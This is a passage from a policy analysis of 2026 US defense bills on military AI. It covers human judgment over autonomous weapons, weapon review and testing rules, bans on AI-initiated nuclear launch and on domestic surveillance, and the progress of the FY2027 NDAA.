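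The senators could have made changes over the weekend, but there appears to be no public evidence that the memo led them to. The Coons-Reed bill's more than 20 pages of procedure, much of it adapted from the 2023 directive, would be hard to draft in three days. Three related bills also predate the memo.

The dispute with Anthropic is a more likely cause. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) made that connection in its headline. Senator Adam Schiff of California, who proposed a bill of his own, said "the past few months" had shown an urgent need for guardrails, according to Gizmodo.

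| Bill | Date in 2026 | What it would do | What the Senate committee did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | March | Ban three uses of AI, including nuclear launch and killing without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | Adopted similar bans on these two uses |
| Gillibrand's bill | June 2 | Ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, among other limits | Left out the ban on nuclear targeting |
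| Kelly-Subramanyam bill | June 4 | Require human supervision, a way to intervene and fail-safes in autonomous weapons | Included substantial portions |
| Coons-Reed bill | June 8 | Require reviews and testing, and ban three uses | Followed it for most of the text |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | June | Give a human commander the final say, require records of targeting and protect whistleblowers | Required targeting records, but adopted a looser rule on human judgment |

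Representative Don Beyer of Virginia sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), whose text is dated July 15, late enough to take account of the memo. The bill would subject autonomous and AI-enabled weapons to "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". The new phrase resembles the memo's emphasis on commanders, though that alone does not show that Beyer was responding to the memo.

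### Human judgment in the Senate bill

The Senate committee would put the directive's central phrase into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also have to design and use weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", words that echo the title of Senator Mark Kelly's bill. To give these phrases some content, the committee listed what a system must have or do:

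- let human operators supervise it
- include a way to intervene or stop it
- have fail-safes that allow manual control
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- comply with international law, the law of armed conflict, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

An engineer or auditor can check most of the items on this list, so it is more useful than the phrase alone. The last item also restores a reference to international law that Biden's framework included and Trump left out of NSPM-11.

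But the Senate's list describes what the machine must make possible, and leaves open what a person must decide. Suppose a commander sends drones to patrol a strait for six hours and lets them attack any vessel their software identifies as a missile boat. An operator watches the video and can call off an attack. The drones could meet every item on the list but would fail the test that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, because nobody approves each target before a drone fires.

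The case for the stricter test is that an operator watching many drones at once may have only seconds to notice that one of them has targeted a fishing boat. The test could be too slow against a sudden missile barrage, but the directive already has exemptions for that kind of defense. Congress could require approval of each target for attacks on people and leave defensive fire against missiles and drones under looser rules.

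The Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), tries to define the "levels". It puts a weapon in Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and in Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. These are levels of risk, although the bill calls them levels of human judgment. It does not require a person to do more to control a Level 2 weapon than a Level 1 weapon, and the same reviews apply to both.

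NOTUS likewise found that the committee didn't explain in its text what human judgment would look like. The omission may be deliberate, as it was in the directive. But if a statute leaves the phrase undefined, the Pentagon gets to define it, much as it does now. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan used nearly the same words in her AI Guardrails Act, so adopting her version would not have solved the problem.

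Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare mainly because its model was not reliable enough. Sen. Slotkin gave a different reason for the limits. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some decisions must stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", so in her view better software would not remove the need for a ban.

Specialists who spoke to Small Wars Journal in June had mixed views of the Senate text. Tsotniashvili called it "a step forward" but feared that without ways to hold people accountable, it might preserve only the appearance of human control. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, said that the more autonomous a weapon is, the more its software developers' decisions determine what happens. The Senate's requirement to record a weapon's targeting logic could help investigators trace an error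 back to those decisions.

### Who would approve a weapon, and which weapons escape review

The Arms Control Association says the committee's text codifies the review process in the 2023 directive. The Coons-Reed bill, which the committee drew on, would change that process in several ways. The under secretary for research and engineering, rather than three senior officials, would conduct both reviews, and would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff only before fielding.

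Both decisions would then rest with Emil Michael, who holds that post. Having fewer reviewers could speed up decisions and make responsibility clearer. But the under secretary for policy, whose office considers diplomatic and strategic effects, would no longer have a formal say. Senator Gallego had warned about such effects in his letter on allied bases.

In other respects the bill is stricter than the directive. An approval would expire after three years, whereas the directive requires a new review only after substantial changes. Weapons that were not reviewed under the old rules would generally have to undergo the new review. The bill also extends reviews to "artificial intelligence capabilities", which could include software that recommends targets but does not fire anything.

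That extension is uncertain because the bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a chatbot that drafts target lists qualifies for this exemption. Others could reply that this reading would defeat the purpose of covering AI capabilities. Congress could settle the matter by naming targeting software in the final text.

Coons-Reed's exemptions for defensive weapons also go further than the directive's. The directive exempts certain human-supervised defenses from the senior reviews but still requires testing and human judgment. Coons-Reed would exempt them from its general policy, its rules on human judgment and its reviews. Its testing rules would not cover them either, because those rules apply only to systems that the policy covers. The separate ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still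 apply.

The most unusual exemption covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The defense secretary could exempt such a weapon after reviewing it and finding it safer and more reliable than continuously supervised alternatives. He would have to notify the congressional defense committees, and the exemption would fail if any of them objected within 30 days.

This would give Congress a role in the decision, which the directive has never done, and would allow for the possibility that a machine might sometimes make fewer mistakes than a tired operator. However, the committee's power to object is legally doubtful, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law. If a court struck down the power to object and left the rest, the secretary would only have to give notice.

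### Testing, records and reports

The closest match to Nguyen's request for independent evaluation is the new task that the committee would give the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Coons-Reed text applies this task to every covered system "regardless of the acquisition pathway or test and evaluation oversight status". Programs that the office stopped overseeing after Hegseth's cuts could therefore return to its authority if they used autonomy or AI.

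Coons and Reed took most of the testing rules from the 2023 directive, but extended them to AI capabilities as well as weapons. The rules specify much of what the memo leaves open when it calls for "rigorous" testing. They would also require many more testers than the office still had.

The committee also wants a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. Near misses can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. If a drone locks onto an ambulance and stops only when its operator intervenes, no one is harmed, but other units using the same software need to know about it.

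NOTUS also reports that the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests. The Coons-Reed bill would also require a report every January until 2037 on how the Pentagon carries out the new rules. NSPM-11 does not expressly require any report to Congress, so these requirements are one of the clearest improvements on the memo. Their value would still depend on whether the Pentagon describes its failures honestly and whether committees read the reports.

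Some assurance measures were already law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the previous year's NDAA required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, and guidelines for buying new ones. The act also created a committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating advanced AI and managing its risks. Trump's order for standard test methods therefore overlapped with work Congress had already required.

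### Nuclear weapons and surveillance

The Senate committee would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Slotkin's bill also covered both launch and detonation, while Coons and Reed had mentioned only launch. Lawmakers from both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York wanted to go further and keep AI out of nuclear targeting. Without that rule, an AI system could rank the cities and bases to strike, and a president who chose from its list would still be making the launch decision. Banning AI from targeting would keep its mistakes from affecting the president's judgment before the launch decision. Depending on its wording, the ban could also stop planners from using AI to check their work or reduce civilian deaths.

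Bloomberg Tax reported that the Senate text would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association found this surveillance provision less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals, and the wording of the Coons-Reed bill helps explain why.

That bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to monitor people in the United States without a warrant based on probable cause. The ban would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems aimed at information that agencies buy from brokers. But it exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". That could mean anything the law does not forbid, which would remove most of the ban and let the Pentagon keep analyzing purchased location records as long as its lawyers considered the practice legal. The ban would be much stronger if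 the exception covered only activities that Congress has specifically authorized. Negotiators could resolve the ambiguity by listing the statutes they have in mind.

As it stands, the provision may do little more than Trump's own ban on unlawful surveillance, which was the line Nguyen wanted Congress to draw. It also binds only the secretary of defense, so it covers the NSA but not the CIA or the FBI.

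Two smaller provisions in the Coons-Reed bill address complaints about the memo. Its policy statement protects the privacy of "United States persons", the broader term that EPIC had preferred to Trump's "American citizens". The bill would also require a privacy assessment for AI that uses either records protected by the Privacy Act or certain health data, restoring part of the written record that agencies had to keep under Biden.

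These bans would also narrow what a company agrees to when it accepts "any lawful use". The contract would exclude the banned uses automatically, so no supplier would have to risk its business by asking for a special clause. A vaguer statute would help less, because the Pentagon would still interpret its own limits.

### What the House bill contains

In its draft, the House committee paid more attention to adopting AI than to limiting it. Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that the draft would train a more AI-literate workforce, speed up the deployment of models and update Pentagon policies on autonomous weapons. The draft did not strengthen human control over those weapons. In a separate statement, the group called the draft weak on attracting AI specialists, on wargaming with AI, and on standards for testing and deploying advanced systems.

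The House Armed Services Committee's draft, the *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, would create a central register of places where the military can test weapons and new technology, and would authorize regional test hubs. These could help carry out the evaluations Nguyen wanted, but providing test sites does not establish which tests a system must pass.

The difference fits a wider pattern. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found the House friendlier to industry and innovation, while the Senate at times took "a more rigid approach", with many reporting requirements.

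| Request | Senate committee bill | House bill | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the revised weapons rules into law (Nguyen) | Codifies much of the 2023 review process | Updates Pentagon policies on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon has published no revised rules to codify |
| Keep humans central to decisions on force (Horowitz) | Requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" | Committee draft adds no stronger human control | "Appropriate levels" has no clear definition |
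| Have a human approve each target (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Requires supervision and a way to intervene | Not in the committee draft | A weapon could still choose targets by itself |
| Assurance and independent evaluation (Nguyen) | Gives the testing office a duty to check AI and autonomous weapons | Test register and regional hubs | The office has lost staff and faces a budget cut |
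| Accountability (Nguyen) | Targeting records, incident repository, reports to Congress | Committee draft lacks clear standards for testing and deployment | Reports depend on the Pentagon's own account |
| Ban unlawful domestic surveillance (Nguyen) | Limits AI monitoring of people in the United States | No comparable ban reported | The Coons-Reed wording has a broad exception for lawful activity |
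| Fund talent and computing (Nguyen) | No matching provision reported | Workforce measures | Congress must appropriate the money in a separate law |

### Objections from the administration

There appears to be no public record of the White House formally objecting to the Senate's AI provisions. The nearest thing is a dispute over whether such legislation would "prohibit" the military from using AI. *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* describes Michael as a staunch advocate of military AI and quotes a critic, González, who called the claim of a prohibition "misleading".

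González was right about the Senate committee's text, which would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The Arms Control Association thought the text largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. The committee also proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, in section 917 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), more than three months before Hegseth announced one.

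The administration could make a better argument from the pace of change in AI. Senator Rounds had warned that an AI policy can be out of date within six months, and Congress usually takes longer than that to amend a law. This is a good reason to keep technical test methods out of the statute, but a weaker one for leaving out a ban on letting AI start a nuclear war, because new models are unlikely to make that ban obsolete.

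The president could also claim that some of these rules interfere with his power as commander in chief. That claim would be strongest against a rule on how to fight a particular battle. It would be weaker against rules on buying and testing weapons, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to fund and regulate the armed forces.

### The votes, and where the bill stood in December

The House bill lost much of its bipartisan support after leaving committee. On June 30 the House rejected the terms of debate, 198–224. According to the Congressional Research Service, those terms would have attached a voter eligibility bill to the defense bill after passage. Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House passed the NDAA on July 22 by 216–212, largely along party lines. Members were voting on record military spending and many other disputes,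 so the result is weak evidence of their views on AI.

The Senate never debated its committee's bill on the floor. An attempt to bring it up failed despite a 50–46 majority, because ending debate normally takes 60 votes. Gillibrand had planned to offer parts of her own bill as an amendment, but without a floor debate she could not do so there.

That left negotiators with one bill that the whole House had passed and another that only a Senate committee had approved. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing those two versions on October 15. By November 13, the two armed services committees were working out a final text in informal talks, according to *Congress Might Sneakily Use Lame Duck* (Ruebner, 2026), an opinion article about a separate dispute over military cooperation with Israel. In such talks, the leaders can keep, rewrite or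 drop any AI provision without a public vote on it.

As of early December 2026, no final text or signed law appears to be public. The delay is not unusual, since Congress has on average finished the bill 45 days after the fiscal year begins on October 1. But the current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so they could try again with stronger language in 2027, though Trump could veto it. Congress overrode his veto of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021.
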